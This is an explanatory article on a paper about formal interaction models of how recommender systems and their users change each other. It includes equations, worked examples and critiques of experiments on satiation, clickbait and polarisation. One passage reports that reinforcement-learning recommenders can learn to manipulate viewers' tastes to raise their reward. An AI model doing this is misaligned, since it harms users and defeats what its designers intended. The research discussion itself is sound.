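# Liu Leqi and co-authors on mathematical models of how AI systems and users shape one another

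## What the paper argues and how it defines a model

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, songs or posts each viewer sees, and it learns from what viewers do. Somebody who watches a few cooking videos gets more of them. After a month, the viewer may like cooking more or may be tired of it. Either way, the software's recommendations have partly caused the clicks it learns from next. Similar feedback loops occur with other AI systems. Job applicants rewrite their CVs to suit the program that screens them, and drivers behave differently around self-driving cars.

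Researchers in machine learning, economics and control theory have written equations for parts of the feedback loop between AI systems and their users. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that anyone who designs, evaluates or audits an AI system that interacts with people should routinely describe mathematically how the system changes its users and how the users change it. They call this description a formal interaction model.

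The paper is by Sarah Dean and Evan Dong of Cornell University, Meena Jagadeesan of the University of California, Berkeley, and Liu Leqi, who listed both Princeton and the University of Texas at Austin. Jagadeesan notes that the names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who did what, and that the group had presented the work under another title at a workshop on recommendation ecosystems at AAAI 2024, a large AI conference. Leqi is now an assistant professor in Austin and a part-time visiting researcher at Google, and works mainly on large language models. Leqi's stated overall aim is to build "controllable machine intelligence that serves humanity safely".

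### What standard designs leave out

The complaint is about design methods more than any one product. For example, many platforms match viewers to videos by learning a list of numbers for each viewer, which represents the viewer's tastes, and another list for each video. The software then recommends videos whose numbers fit the viewer's. In the simplest version, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Nothing in that calculation lets a recommendation alter the viewer's list. This is the static-preference assumption, that what a user wants stays the same whatever the system does. The video's list is static too, so the calculation can't represent video creators changing what they make once they notice what the software tends to recommend.

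A platform can retrain every night to update the viewer's numbers, but retraining only picks up changes that have already happened. It doesn't let the platform predict, before showing someone a hundred cooking videos, how those videos will change that person.

Dean and colleagues find the same gap elsewhere in machine learning. In supervised learning, a program learns from a large fixed set of examples, and engineers usually test it on similar examples. Once in use, the program changes the people it makes predictions about, and new data stop resembling the data it learned from. A lender whose model favours some feature of an application will soon see more applications with that feature.

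Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward over many steps, looks like a better candidate because it accounts for the consequences of actions over time. But engineers often train these programs on simplified simulations of users. According to Dean and colleagues, most of these simulations ignore the effect on creators and hold the stock of content fixed. Some do let viewers' tastes change in response to the program, but the program can then end up manipulating those tastes to increase its reward, even though no one intended it to.

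In that last case, the designers did represent the effect on users, and the program exploited it, so the problem doesn't really fit a complaint about neglect. A formal interaction model is not a safeguard in itself, because what the designer asks the system to maximise still matters. A good model could make manipulation easier to learn.

The 2024 preprint is presented as a "position paper", and according to its abstract, design "rarely" accounts for how AI and users shape one another. TMLR (2025), the digest of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, listed the paper among its acceptances on 29 June 2025. In the journal's abstract, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, call it a "survey paper" and write that design "only sometimes" does so. They now discuss the development of formal interaction models, which they had argued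 for in the preprint. They give no reason for the change in the abstract, and they repeat word for word their call to use these models in designing, evaluating and auditing AI systems.

The softer wording is easier to defend. The preprint supports "rarely" by describing standard methods and giving examples of harm, but it doesn't count deployed systems. On clickbait, it cites a 2012 post in which YouTube explained why it focuses on watch time, so at least one large platform had noticed by then that its choice of measure affects what people upload. Another paper, *Human-AI Coevolution* (2025), also describes the loop between users and AI as understudied, but it proposes a new field to study that loop, so it is not the most neutral source on how large the gap is.

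### The definition

Dean and colleagues borrow their notation from dynamical systems, the mathematics of things that change over time, and in particular from a 1989 treatment by the systems theorist Jan Willems. Each party has an internal state $x$, which is whatever it carries from one moment to the next. For a viewer that might be a taste or an attention span. For a recommender it might be the current estimate of the viewer's taste. At each time step $t$ the party receives an input $u_t$, and a disturbance $w_t$ covers everything the model leaves out, such as a bad night's sleep or a big news story. Two rules then say what happens:

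$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

The function $f$ is the state update, which gives the next internal state from the present one and the latest input. The function $g$ is the measurement equation, which turns the state and the input into an observable output $y_t$, such as a click or a watch time. The only general restriction is that causes come before effects, so today's output cannot depend on tomorrow's input.

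A formal interaction model connects several parties of this kind. Each user $i$ has a state and a pair of rules ($x^i$, $f^i$, $g^i$), and the AI system has its own ($x^a$, $f^a$, $g^a$). The system's output at step $t$, say a recommended video, is the user's input at step $t$. The outputs of all the users at step $t$ together form the system's input at step $t+1$. The recommender never receives a viewer's taste directly, so it has to infer it from what the viewer did.

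Most importantly, the definition also requires the user's state update $f^i$ to respond to the AI system's output. Suppose a recommender gradually learns about viewers whose tastes never change. Clicks change its estimate of those tastes, the estimate changes the recommendations, and the recommendations change which clicks are possible. Dean and colleagues do not count this feedback loop because the viewers themselves stay the same. They exclude two simulation studies for this reason, one by Allison Chaney and colleagues from 2018 and one by Masoud Mansoury and colleagues from 2020. The first found that such feedback makes users' behaviour more alike and leaves them worse served. A loop can therefore do harm without changing anybody's preferences, and an auditor who looked only at models that meet the definition would miss that harm.

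The condition also sets no minimum effect size. A user's state must respond "nontrivially", but an effect of one per cent meets that requirement just as an effect of fifty per cent does. The definition doesn't settle whether a given system shapes its users enough to matter, which has to be measured.

The definition is otherwise broad. An AI system is any algorithm that turns data into predictions, decisions or other outputs, and a user is any human who interacts with it, even indirectly. The internal state can be a taste, but for a creator it can also be a decision about what to make next or whether to stay on the platform. Dean and colleagues also include models of how drivers react to an autonomous car, and strategic classification, which studies how people try to get a favourable decision by changing the information a decision rule uses.

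The framework most similar to this definition is performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced in 2020. It also starts from the fact that a prediction can change what it predicts. But it models the population as a whole, while a formal interaction model has equations for each person. In performative prediction, once a predictor with settings $\theta$ is in use, the data follow a distribution $D(\theta)$, which describes the spread of cases across everybody.

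The difference is clear when people's tastes move in opposite directions. Suppose a thousand viewers drift from news to cooking while a thousand others drift from cooking to news. The spread of tastes stays the same, so a model of the spread alone shows no change, though two thousand people now want something else. Equations for individuals can be combined to describe the population, but they can't be recovered from a description of the population, because many different sets of them fit it.

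This extra detail requires the model to describe individuals correctly. In 2021 Jagadeesan, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt found that the standard models of individual behaviour in strategic classification fail to capture the shifts in data that occur in practice. A lender who cares only about the error rate on next year's applicants might reasonably prefer to model the distribution directly, but someone who worries about what a video feed does to a particular teenager needs a model of individuals.

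### A worked example: boredom

Dean and colleagues illustrate the definition with a single viewer who gets bored. The viewer's internal state $x_t$ is an attention span. The input is the quality $q_t$ of the recommended video, and the output $y_t$ is how long the viewer watches:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + q_t, \qquad y_t = q_t\,x_t$$

Half of the attention span fades at each step, and the quality of the video just shown adds to what remains. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention. The 0.5 is illustrative and was not estimated from data.

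Suppose the viewer starts with an attention span of 1 and has four videos, two good ones of quality 1 and two poor ones of quality 0.2. We calculated the numbers from here on ourselves, using the two rules.

| Video | Quality (good first) | Attention | Watch time | Quality (alternating) | Attention | Watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
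| 3 | 0.2 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 1.35 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.075 | 0.215 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Total | | | 3.065 | | | 2.045 |

The same four videos get about 50% more watch time in the best of the six possible orders than in the worst. If the attention span stayed at 1, the total would be 2.4 in any order. The model would then no longer count as a formal interaction model, because nothing the recommender did would affect the viewer's state.

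A recommender that treated attention as fixed and watch time as a sign of quality would score a good video at 1.5 when it came second in the first sequence and at 0.7 when it came second in the other, though the quality is identical. More data of the same sort would not correct this error, because it comes from what the recommender showed beforehand.

The size of the lead also depends on how many videos are counted. Putting the good videos first produces more watch time over four videos, but it leaves the viewer with an attention span of about 0.74, compared with 1.44 for the alternating order. If a fifth video of quality 1 followed, the viewer would watch it for almost twice as long after the alternating order, which would shrink the lead but not eliminate it.

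Over a long run, the effect of quality compounds. If every video has the same quality $q$, attention settles at $x = 2q$, the solution of $x = 0.5x + q$, and each video is then watched for a time of $2q^2$. Watch time per video settles at 2 for a feed of good videos ($q = 1$) and 0.08 for a feed of poor ones ($q = 0.2$), a ratio of 25 to 1. With a fixed attention span, the ratio would be 5 to 1.

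This calculation covers only half of a coupled system, because it fixes the order of the videos in advance. Dean and colleagues describe the recommender only in general terms. Its state could be an estimate of the viewer's interests, which it updates from the last watch time and uses to pick the next video. A model of the whole system would also have to specify how the recommender updates that estimate and how it picks the video.

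### What the models are for

Dean and colleagues propose four uses, and the bored viewer can serve for all of them.

- Specify. A programmer who wants to simulate the viewer has to commit to a rule for how attention fades and recovers, instead of leaving the matter vague. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues did this kind of work in 2020, with simulators of bank lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention that show how fairness develops over time.
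- Monitor. An analyst with real viewing data can try to estimate the 0.5, and find out how strong the effect is and which viewers it touches most. Daniel Björkegren and colleagues measured what it cost people to manipulate a decision rule in a large field experiment in Kenya. A model that fails its test is informative too, as when an experiment with comics by Leqi and co-authors contradicted the assumption of fixed preferences.
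- Anticipate. One can run the model under conditions that do not exist yet, for example with a recommender that always puts its best videos first. In 2019 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used a mathematical model to work out how a scoring rule affects whether people put their effort into real improvement or into gaming the score.
- Control. A designer might reward the recommender for the attention span it leaves behind as well as for the watch time it collects. Where no change to the algorithm would help, or the platform has no incentive to make one, the model might point to a change in the interface or in public policy.

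The paper supports some of these uses better than others. As evidence that mathematics can reveal the limits of technical fixes, which is part of the fourth use, Dean and colleagues cite two 2017 results on trade-offs between definitions of fairness. They acknowledge that neither result involves a formal interaction model, so these examples show only that mathematics of some kind has helped.

### Do people behave like aircraft?

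Dean and colleagues also cite two precedents from before modern AI in which, they think, models of this sort were crucial to success. The first is market design, especially the match that assigns US medical graduates to hospital residencies. A model of how the matching procedure affects the incentives of residents and hospitals informed its design, and the work led to a Nobel Prize in economics. The second is physical engineering. Aerospace engineers steer vehicles with models of aerodynamics and orbital mechanics, and SpaceX used such models to develop reusable rockets.

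Flight is the weaker comparison because the laws of motion are the same for every rocket and don't change from year to year, while nobody has found a similar law for attention or taste. There is no obvious reason to expect a coefficient that fits one viewer to fit another, or to fit the same viewer a few months later. The models that Dean and colleagues collect differ even in the direction of the effect. In some, viewers drift towards what the software shows them, while in others they turn away from it or tire of it temporarily. The boredom example favours showing the good videos back to back, whereas a model of satiation (the fall in enjoyment after repeated exposure to the same kind of thing) generally favours spacing similar videos out, so an engineer who picked the wrong model would make the recommendations worse.

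As a precedent, the residency match has the advantage of concerning people, but its designers took those people's preferences as given. They modelled what applicants would do to get what they wanted, and didn't need to predict how the match would change what a young doctor wants. In the basic version of the procedure, a theorem shows that applicants do best by ranking hospitals in their true order of preference, whatever those preferences are. This approach carries over fairly well to creators who compete for recommendations, whose goals a modeller can often guess, but badly to viewers whose tastes are changing, because the match succeeded under the assumption that preferences are fixed, which Dean and colleagues want recommender designers to give up.

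The project may still work without perfect laws, as engineering does. An autopilot uses an approximate model of the aircraft and corrects its errors against instruments many times a second. A recommender with a rough model of its viewers might work in a similar way if its instruments were as good. But watch time is harder to interpret than an altimeter reading because it combines two quantities. In the boredom example, it is quality multiplied by attention, so a reading of 0.35 could mean a poor video with an attentive viewer or a much better video with a viewer whose attention has nearly run out.

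## Choosing a model and testing it on people

Dean and colleagues think no single kind of formal interaction model suits every purpose, and they describe four design choices. Style is the discipline the equations come from, such as control theory, psychology or game theory, and it largely determines what goes into the internal state. Granularity is how much the modeller specifies, from a list of inputs and outputs to exact formulas. Mathematical complexity is how many variables the model has and how complicated its rules are. Measurability is how well the modeller can estimate the model's quantities from real data, which is easy for watch time but may be impossible for a psychological state.

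Which choice matters most depends on the use. Granularity matters most for specifying, because a simulator can't run on an incomplete rule. Measurability matters most for monitoring, and simplicity for anticipating harm, because the aim there is to see what drives it. Control is harder because several choices matter at once. The system can only optimise something it can measure, and mathematicians can only prove guarantees about fairly simple models, but a remedy that relies on an exact formula may fail if the formula is wrong. An engineer who reuses a simulator's detailed equations to design a remedy takes on that risk.

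These guidelines don't help much when two models are about equally detailed, simple and measurable but disagree about what people do, as is the case with models of taste.

### Three assumptions about taste

To describe how tastes change, a modeller can use a rule from existing research or learn one from data, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out. Psychology has several such rules, and they conflict.

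One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, write the viewer's list of taste numbers as $\pi_t$ and the recommended item's list as $v_t$:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(v_t - \pi_t)$$

Each showing moves the viewer's taste a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the item, whether or not the viewer liked it. In one experiment they cite, people saw repeated pictures of invented products, and each extra viewing raised their rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

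Under biased assimilation, taste moves towards content the viewer likes and away from content the viewer dislikes. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, adapt this rule from research on how opinions polarise:

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\,q_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the viewer's taste, $q_t$ is the item, and $p_t \cdot q_t$ is the viewer's rating of the item, between −1 and 1. The number $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\propto$ means that the result is rescaled to a fixed length. A negative rating reverses the step.

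The table applies both rules to a viewer who repeatedly sees the same cooking video, with $\gamma = \eta = 0.1$.

| Showings | Mere exposure, first rating −0.6 | Biased assimilation, first rating −0.6 | Mere exposure, first rating 0.6 | Biased assimilation, first rating 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.44 | −0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.06 | −0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.81 | −0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

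If a recommender keeps showing cooking to a viewer who dislikes it at first, one rule predicts that the viewer will come to like it, and the other predicts that the dislike will grow. For a viewer who already likes cooking, the predictions are nearly the same. Recommenders mostly show people what they seem to like, so their ordinary records contain few cases that would distinguish the two rules.

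The third assumption is satiation, for which Curmei and colleagues also cite short experiments. In one, listeners' reported happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. Laboratory evidence therefore supports repetition both raising and lowering enjoyment, and the result probably depends on the material and the timing. Curmei and colleagues simulated their models but did not test the predictions on data from a deployed recommender, and they say the models need such validation before anyone uses them for a real system.

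### Satiation in detail

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, build satiation into a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the reward each pick brings. The standard version assumes that each option's rewards come from a distribution that never changes. In theirs, every option has its own satiation level $s$. Leaving out random noise, the level and the reward at step $t$ are:

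$$s_t = \gamma\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1}), \qquad \text{reward}_t = b - \lambda s_t$$

The input $u$ is 1 if the algorithm showed the option and 0 if it didn't. The base reward $b$ is the reward for a viewer with no satiation. The share of satiation that carries over to the next step is $\gamma$, and $\lambda$ is how strongly satiation reduces the reward. This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the $\gamma$ in the mere-exposure rule.

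When $b = 3$, $\lambda = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, satiation is zero at the first showing and the reward is 3. At the second, satiation is 0.5 and the reward is 1.5. At the third, satiation is $0.5 \times (0.5 + 1) = 0.75$ and the reward is 0.75. If the algorithm shows something else at the second step, satiation decays to 0.25 by the third step, and the reward rises to 2.25.

A "greedy" recommender always picks the option with the highest immediate reward. Leqi and colleagues prove that this is the best possible policy when all options have the same $b$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ and there is no noise. The greedy recommender then rotates through the options. Rotation is best whatever values the options share, so the engineer doesn't need to know them. With two options that both have the numbers above, alternating over four steps brings 3 + 3 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 10.5, while showing each one twice in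 a row brings 9.

Greedy choice can fail when the options differ. Suppose a viewer's base reward is 1.75 for cooking videos and 1 for gardening videos, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for both, and there are three slots to fill. A greedy recommender shows cooking twice, for rewards of 1.75 and 1.25. By the third slot the two kinds are tied at 1, so the total is 4. Showing cooking, gardening, then cooking gives a total of 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25, because the viewer gets a break from cooking before tiring of it enough to prefer gardening. A greedy recommender won't schedule that break because it maximizes only the current reward.

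Planning ahead fixes this, but the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with their length. In a simulation with five options and 30 steps, finding the best full schedule took 1,610 seconds. Planning up to 15 steps at a time took no more than two seconds and earned a similar total.

All of this assumes that the recommender knows the parameters of the equations. To estimate them, Leqi and colleagues' algorithm first shows each option many times in a row and fits the equations to the falling rewards. It then uses the fitted equations to plan. In a run of 400 recommendations, the first phase takes up roughly 54. This phase deliberately bores the viewer to collect good data, which a commercial platform might not want to do. Leqi and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simulated viewers.

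### What ratings can and can't reveal

The algorithm needs those repeated showings to make the model identifiable, meaning that only one set of hidden quantities could have produced the data. In the satiation model, the drop in reward between the first and second showing equals $\lambda\gamma$, so two showings can't determine either number separately. If the first reward is 3, the second is 1.5 both for a viewer with $\lambda = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ and for one with $\lambda = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.75$. The second viewer's satiation fades more slowly, so that viewer needs a longer rest. If ratings had no noise, a third showing in a row would separate the two viewers, with rewards of 0.75 and 0.375. Real ratings are noisy, and the estimation error shrinks only with the square root of the number of showings, so halving the error takes about four times as many showings.

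To get a rating, a recommender has to show the viewer the item, which may change the taste that the rating is supposed to measure. Dean and Morgenstern work out conditions under which the recommender can still recover the viewer's original taste from a series of ratings. Their method works backwards through the biased-assimilation rule, so it relies on that rule being right. If tastes actually change through mere exposure, the method could return a precise but wrong estimate.

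An experimenter who controls what people see has a better chance of finding out which rule is right.

### The comics experiment

Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested the assumption that preferences are static on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read 50 comics in under 30 minutes and rated each one from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series: a gag series and one each about conservative politics, liberal politics, family life and office life. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks, and these 316 were spread over seven conditions.

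The key test compares two of those conditions. Forty people read the five series in rotation, and another 38 read the same comics in blocks, ten from one series, then ten from the next. If tastes were fixed, the average rating of each series should be about the same in both groups. The table gives each series' average rating in rotation minus its average in blocks.

| Series | All readers | Light readers | Heavy readers |
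|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal politics | 0.573 | 1.475 | −0.664 |
| Conservative politics | 0.445 | 1.274 | −0.694 |
| Family | 0.290 | 0.784 | −0.394 |
| Gags | 0.132 | 0.635 | −0.556 |
| Office | 0.047 | 0.552 | −0.647 |

For all readers together, the differences were statistically significant for the two political series and the family series, but not for the other two. Leqi and colleagues allowed a 10 per cent chance of at least one false positive across the five tests. At the more usual 5 per cent, the difference for the family series would no longer be significant.

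Light readers gave higher ratings in rotation, as the satiation model predicts. Heavy readers, who read comics daily, gave higher ratings in blocks. No version of the model can produce that result, because $\lambda$ can't be negative and rotation always leaves more time for recovery. Heavy readers may not respond to repetition as the model assumes, perhaps because they like a series more as they read more of it, or their result may have another cause.

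The differences among heavy readers could be due to chance. There were only 17 heavy readers in the rotation group and 16 in the block group, so a few generous raters in the block group could have raised all five averages at once. The differences are similar across the series and fairly stable through the session, which fits this explanation. Among light readers, the gap grows as the session goes on, which looks more like satiation.

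The statistics are also less reliable than they appear. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because Leqi and colleagues resampled single ratings, as if one person's ten ratings of a series came from ten different people. In fact, people who rate one comic generously tend to rate the others generously too. The significance test, as they describe it, shuffles whole participants and should avoid this problem, yet its results are about as strong as the narrow intervals would suggest. Over all 50 comics, the rotation group gave 316.5 points on average and the block group 301.6, with 95 per cent ranges from roughly 200 to over 400 points in each group. Given that variation and only about 40 people per group, a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance. The data are public, so someone could rerun the analysis with each person's ratings kept together.

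If the differences are real, the order of the cartoons affected ratings within half an hour, which contradicts an algorithm's assumption that rewards are fixed. This is much weaker evidence of a lasting change in preferences, because nobody asked the readers again a week later. Even the satiation model keeps the base reward constant. The ratings might also have changed without any change in enjoyment, since someone reading a tenth political cartoon in a row may compare it with the previous nine, while someone reading different types in rotation would compare it with a gag cartoon.

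Fatigue might also have affected the ratings, and Leqi and colleagues acknowledge that few people read 50 comics in one sitting. But ordinary tiredness would raise ratings for the earlier blocks and lower them for the later ones relative to the rotation, which should roughly cancel out over the five series. It would explain the overall gap only if blocks were more tiring than rotation. The experimenters chose comics partly because most people have no strong feelings about them beforehand, so the effect might be smaller for something like music, where tastes are more settled.

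### High ratings and satisfied readers

In the other conditions, readers either chose each series themselves or got recommendations from one of four standard bandit algorithms. Afterwards, everyone said whether the sequence had captured their preferences well.

| Condition | People | Average total rating | Said it captured their preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit (samples the series, then sticks with the best) | 39 | 324.5 | 76.9% |
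| Upper confidence bound (favours series that rate well or are still uncertain) | 40 | 323.7 | 75.0% |
| Reader's own choice | 74 | 319.4 | 81.1% |
| Rotation | 40 | 316.5 | 77.5% |
| Thompson sampling (picks by random draws from its current estimates) | 44 | 312.4 | 72.7% |
| Epsilon-greedy (shows the best so far 90% of the time, otherwise a random series) | 41 | 307.6 | 80.5% |
| Blocks | 38 | 301.6 | 63.2% |

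The rankings by total rating and by satisfaction differ. Epsilon-greedy came second to last on ratings but second on satisfaction. This difference would matter for design, because bandit algorithms are built to maximise the total rating. But Leqi and colleagues call this part exploratory, and only the block group's satisfaction differed significantly from that of readers who chose for themselves. The satisfaction question also slightly favours those readers, since people who picked their own comics have an obvious reason to say that the sequence matched their preferences.

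Explore-then-commit had the highest average total even though it settled on one series after about six comics. That policy should have done badly if satiation were as severe as in the worked example, where the third showing is worth a quarter of the first, so any satiation with comics is probably mild.

### A measurement from Kenya

People's responses are easier to measure when they are behaviors and the experimenter can vary the incentive. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built a smartphone app that recorded how people in Kenya used their phones and paid them based on that use. The app imitated lenders who set credit limits from phone data, and whose borrowers learn which habits raise the limit.

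In their model, people have a natural level of each behaviour and change it when they are rewarded for doing so. In the simplest case, the change equals the reward per unit of behaviour divided by a number that reflects how hard the behaviour is to fake. To estimate these numbers, the researchers randomly assigned people to different payment rules, such as one that rewarded outgoing calls in a given week. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier to manipulate than incoming. The variability of someone's talk time was harder to fake than its average. People who described themselves as tech-savvy found manipulation easier.

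The researchers then used these estimates to design decision rules that account for gaming, and tested them on people with money at stake. The new rules were more accurate on average than standard ones. Telling people exactly how a rule worked cut the performance of standard rules by 23 per cent and that of the new ones by 9.3 per cent. This is a harder test than the comics experiment, because the model had to predict responses well enough to improve a decision. However, the model doesn't cover changing tastes. It treats the natural level of behaviour as fixed, so people in the model who start sending more texts for money go back to their old habits when the money stops.

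### Few models reach this stage

Tests like these were unusual in the research on recommender systems that Dean and colleagues reviewed in 2024. Most of the models they found were used to anticipate or control effects on society, and few were used to specify interactions for realistic simulators or to monitor real interactions. They blame this partly on a split between the researchers who write formal models and those who build simulators or recommenders, and they suggest a shared platform where modelers could deposit their work for the builders to use. They also found that models of viewers mostly track how one person's taste changes, while models of creators mostly use game theory to study competition, and hardly any combine the two.

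Some later work does start from real data. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a simulator that creates artificial new users of a music service, with tastes inferred from what earlier users went on to play. Inferring tastes this way is "specifying" in Dean and colleagues' sense, although it estimates the tastes people already have, not how recommendations change them.

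Theoretical work has also continued in 2026. *Human-AI Coevolution Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical theory of long-term relationships between people and AI systems, and *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes in words how a chatbot and its user adapt to each other over hundreds of conversations. Both sets of ideas still need to be tested. *Human--AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026), whose subtitle includes the phrase "formal interaction model", is closer to monitoring. It treats each exchange as a step from one state to the next and includes the user's assessment of the AI's answer. But the state is that of the computation the user and AI are working on, so such a record could show how a debugging session went without showing whether the user's preferences had changed.

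## Predicting harm and designing remedies

With a formal interaction model, an analyst can replace one algorithm with another on paper, keep the same assumptions about people, and work out how those people would respond. How much to trust the prediction depends on which assumptions produce it.

### Clickbait as a competition

Creators compete for a limited number of recommendations. A new ranking rule changes what each creator has reason to make, and each creator's choice affects what is worth making for the others. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, where no creator could gain by changing their content while everyone else's stays the same.

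Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study creators who can raise engagement either by making better videos or by adding clickbait. Each creator chooses a level of quality $q$ and a level of clickbait $g$. In the simplest version of the model:

$$\text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{cost} = q + \gamma g, \qquad \text{viewer's utility} = \alpha + q - g/t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the cost of clickbait relative to quality, $\alpha$ is the utility a viewer gets from a video made with no effort, and $t$ is the viewer's tolerance for clickbait. Viewers refuse any video that gives them utility below zero. Among the videos a viewer would accept, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement. The creator of that video earns 1, and all creators incur their costs whether or not their video is shown.

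The table gives our own calculation of the equilibrium for two creators and identical viewers, with $\alpha = t = 1$. All figures are averages for the video the viewer watches.

| Ranking rule | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | Viewer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, clickbait free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By engagement, clickbait half as costly as quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
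| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When adding clickbait takes no effort, a creator adds it until the viewer is only just willing to watch. For a video of quality $q$, this happens at a clickbait level of $g = q + 1$. Higher quality still helps the creator, because viewers tolerate more clickbait in a better video. If a rival always chose a quality of 0.5, a creator could win every time with 0.51, so no fixed choice is stable. At equilibrium, each creator picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, and the better video wins. The viewer gains nothing from that quality, because the clickbait cancels it out.

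Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement leaves viewers worse off than recommending videos at random, and that quality falls as clickbait takes more effort to make. Both results hold for any number of creators, provided that viewers are alike and would get some benefit from a video made with no effort. Random recommendation does better only because it gives creators no reason to add clickbait. Quality falls because creators still need clickbait to win, and the extra effort they put into it no longer goes into the rest of the video. With two kinds of viewer, either rule can be better for viewers in a version of the model based on watch time.

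Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would then need less effort to work out how to game them. In the table, when clickbait goes from taking no effort to taking half as much as quality, quality drops sharply but the viewer's utility rises slightly because there is less clickbait. Someone who cares about the viewer's experience might therefore oppose publishing the formulas.

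The model may also understate the harm, because it assumes viewers can judge a video perfectly before watching and will leave as soon as they have something better to do. Under these assumptions, the platform can never make viewers worse off than if they had stayed away, so the model leaves out people who regret an evening of scrolling.

Among videos aimed at the same kind of viewer, those with more clickbait should have at least as much quality as those with less, because viewers would otherwise refuse them. This prediction doesn't depend on the model's exact formulas. Immorlica and colleagues checked it against a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using a tweet's anger as a proxy for clickbait and its number of favourites as a proxy for quality. The correlation was 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological feeds. This is weak support, since a favourite is itself a form of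 engagement and angry tweets may get favourites because they are angry.

A platform that lives on advertising may care more about engagement than about the viewer's utility. If viewers are alike, ranking by engagement brings in at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. But Immorlica and colleagues construct a case where ranking by engagement brings in less, because there are many kinds of viewer, each with a different tolerance for clickbait. Each creator can hope to win only a small share of the audience, and so invests little in quality. A platform with a varied audience might gain from rewarding quality, but it can't observe quality directly and would have to rely on something like occasional viewer ratings.

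When a platform has no such incentive, Dean and colleagues suggest changing the interface or public policy. They don't propose a particular design or law, or explain how a regulator would get the data to fit a model to a company's users.

### Joining viewers and creators

In the clickbait model, creators adapt but viewers' tastes stay fixed. This is typical of the split Dean and colleagues had found between models of creators and models of viewers. The one recent exception they named tracks whether both groups stay on a platform, but not what viewers like or creators make. They expected interactions between creators and viewers to drive problems such as polarisation and addiction.

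Sarah Dean returned to the problem in May 2026 with *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026). She and her co-authors use the notation of the 2024 paper to describe viewers, creators and the recommender as one coupled system. They treat choosing recommendations as a control problem, like steering a vehicle, and look for remedies on both sides.

Their viewer example concerns polarisation. A viewer's opinion, between 0 and 1, moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each recommended item. The platform shows content at 1 to viewers above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. If the fraction is a tenth, we calculate that two viewers who start at 0.6 and 0.4 reach about 0.86 and 0.14 after ten recommendations. Mixing in random content reduces both polarisation and engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues prefer to guarantee each viewpoint a minimum of visibility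 and then pick the most relevant items that meet the guarantee. A viewer might then see an opposing view on a subject they already follow.

The creator example has three groups of viewers and three creators. The table shows how much each group values each creator's content.

| Viewers | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
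| Group 3 (10 people) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A recommender that optimizes only for the present shows Creator 1 to the two large groups and Creator 2 to the small one, group 3, so everybody gets 0.9. But Creator 2 then reaches only 10 of the 210 viewers, and creators in this model tend to quit when they reach fewer than 10 per cent. Once Creator 2 quits, group 3 can get at most 0.2.

One remedy guarantees every creator a minimum share of recommendations. This keeps Creator 2 but also forces people to watch Creator 3, whom hardly anyone likes. The other guarantees a minimum of opportunity, under which a creator's share depends on how much viewers value the content. It protects Creator 2 and gives Creator 3 almost nothing. De Pasquale and colleagues find that it works better here, though they would want to keep Creator 3 if no one else offered some viewpoint.

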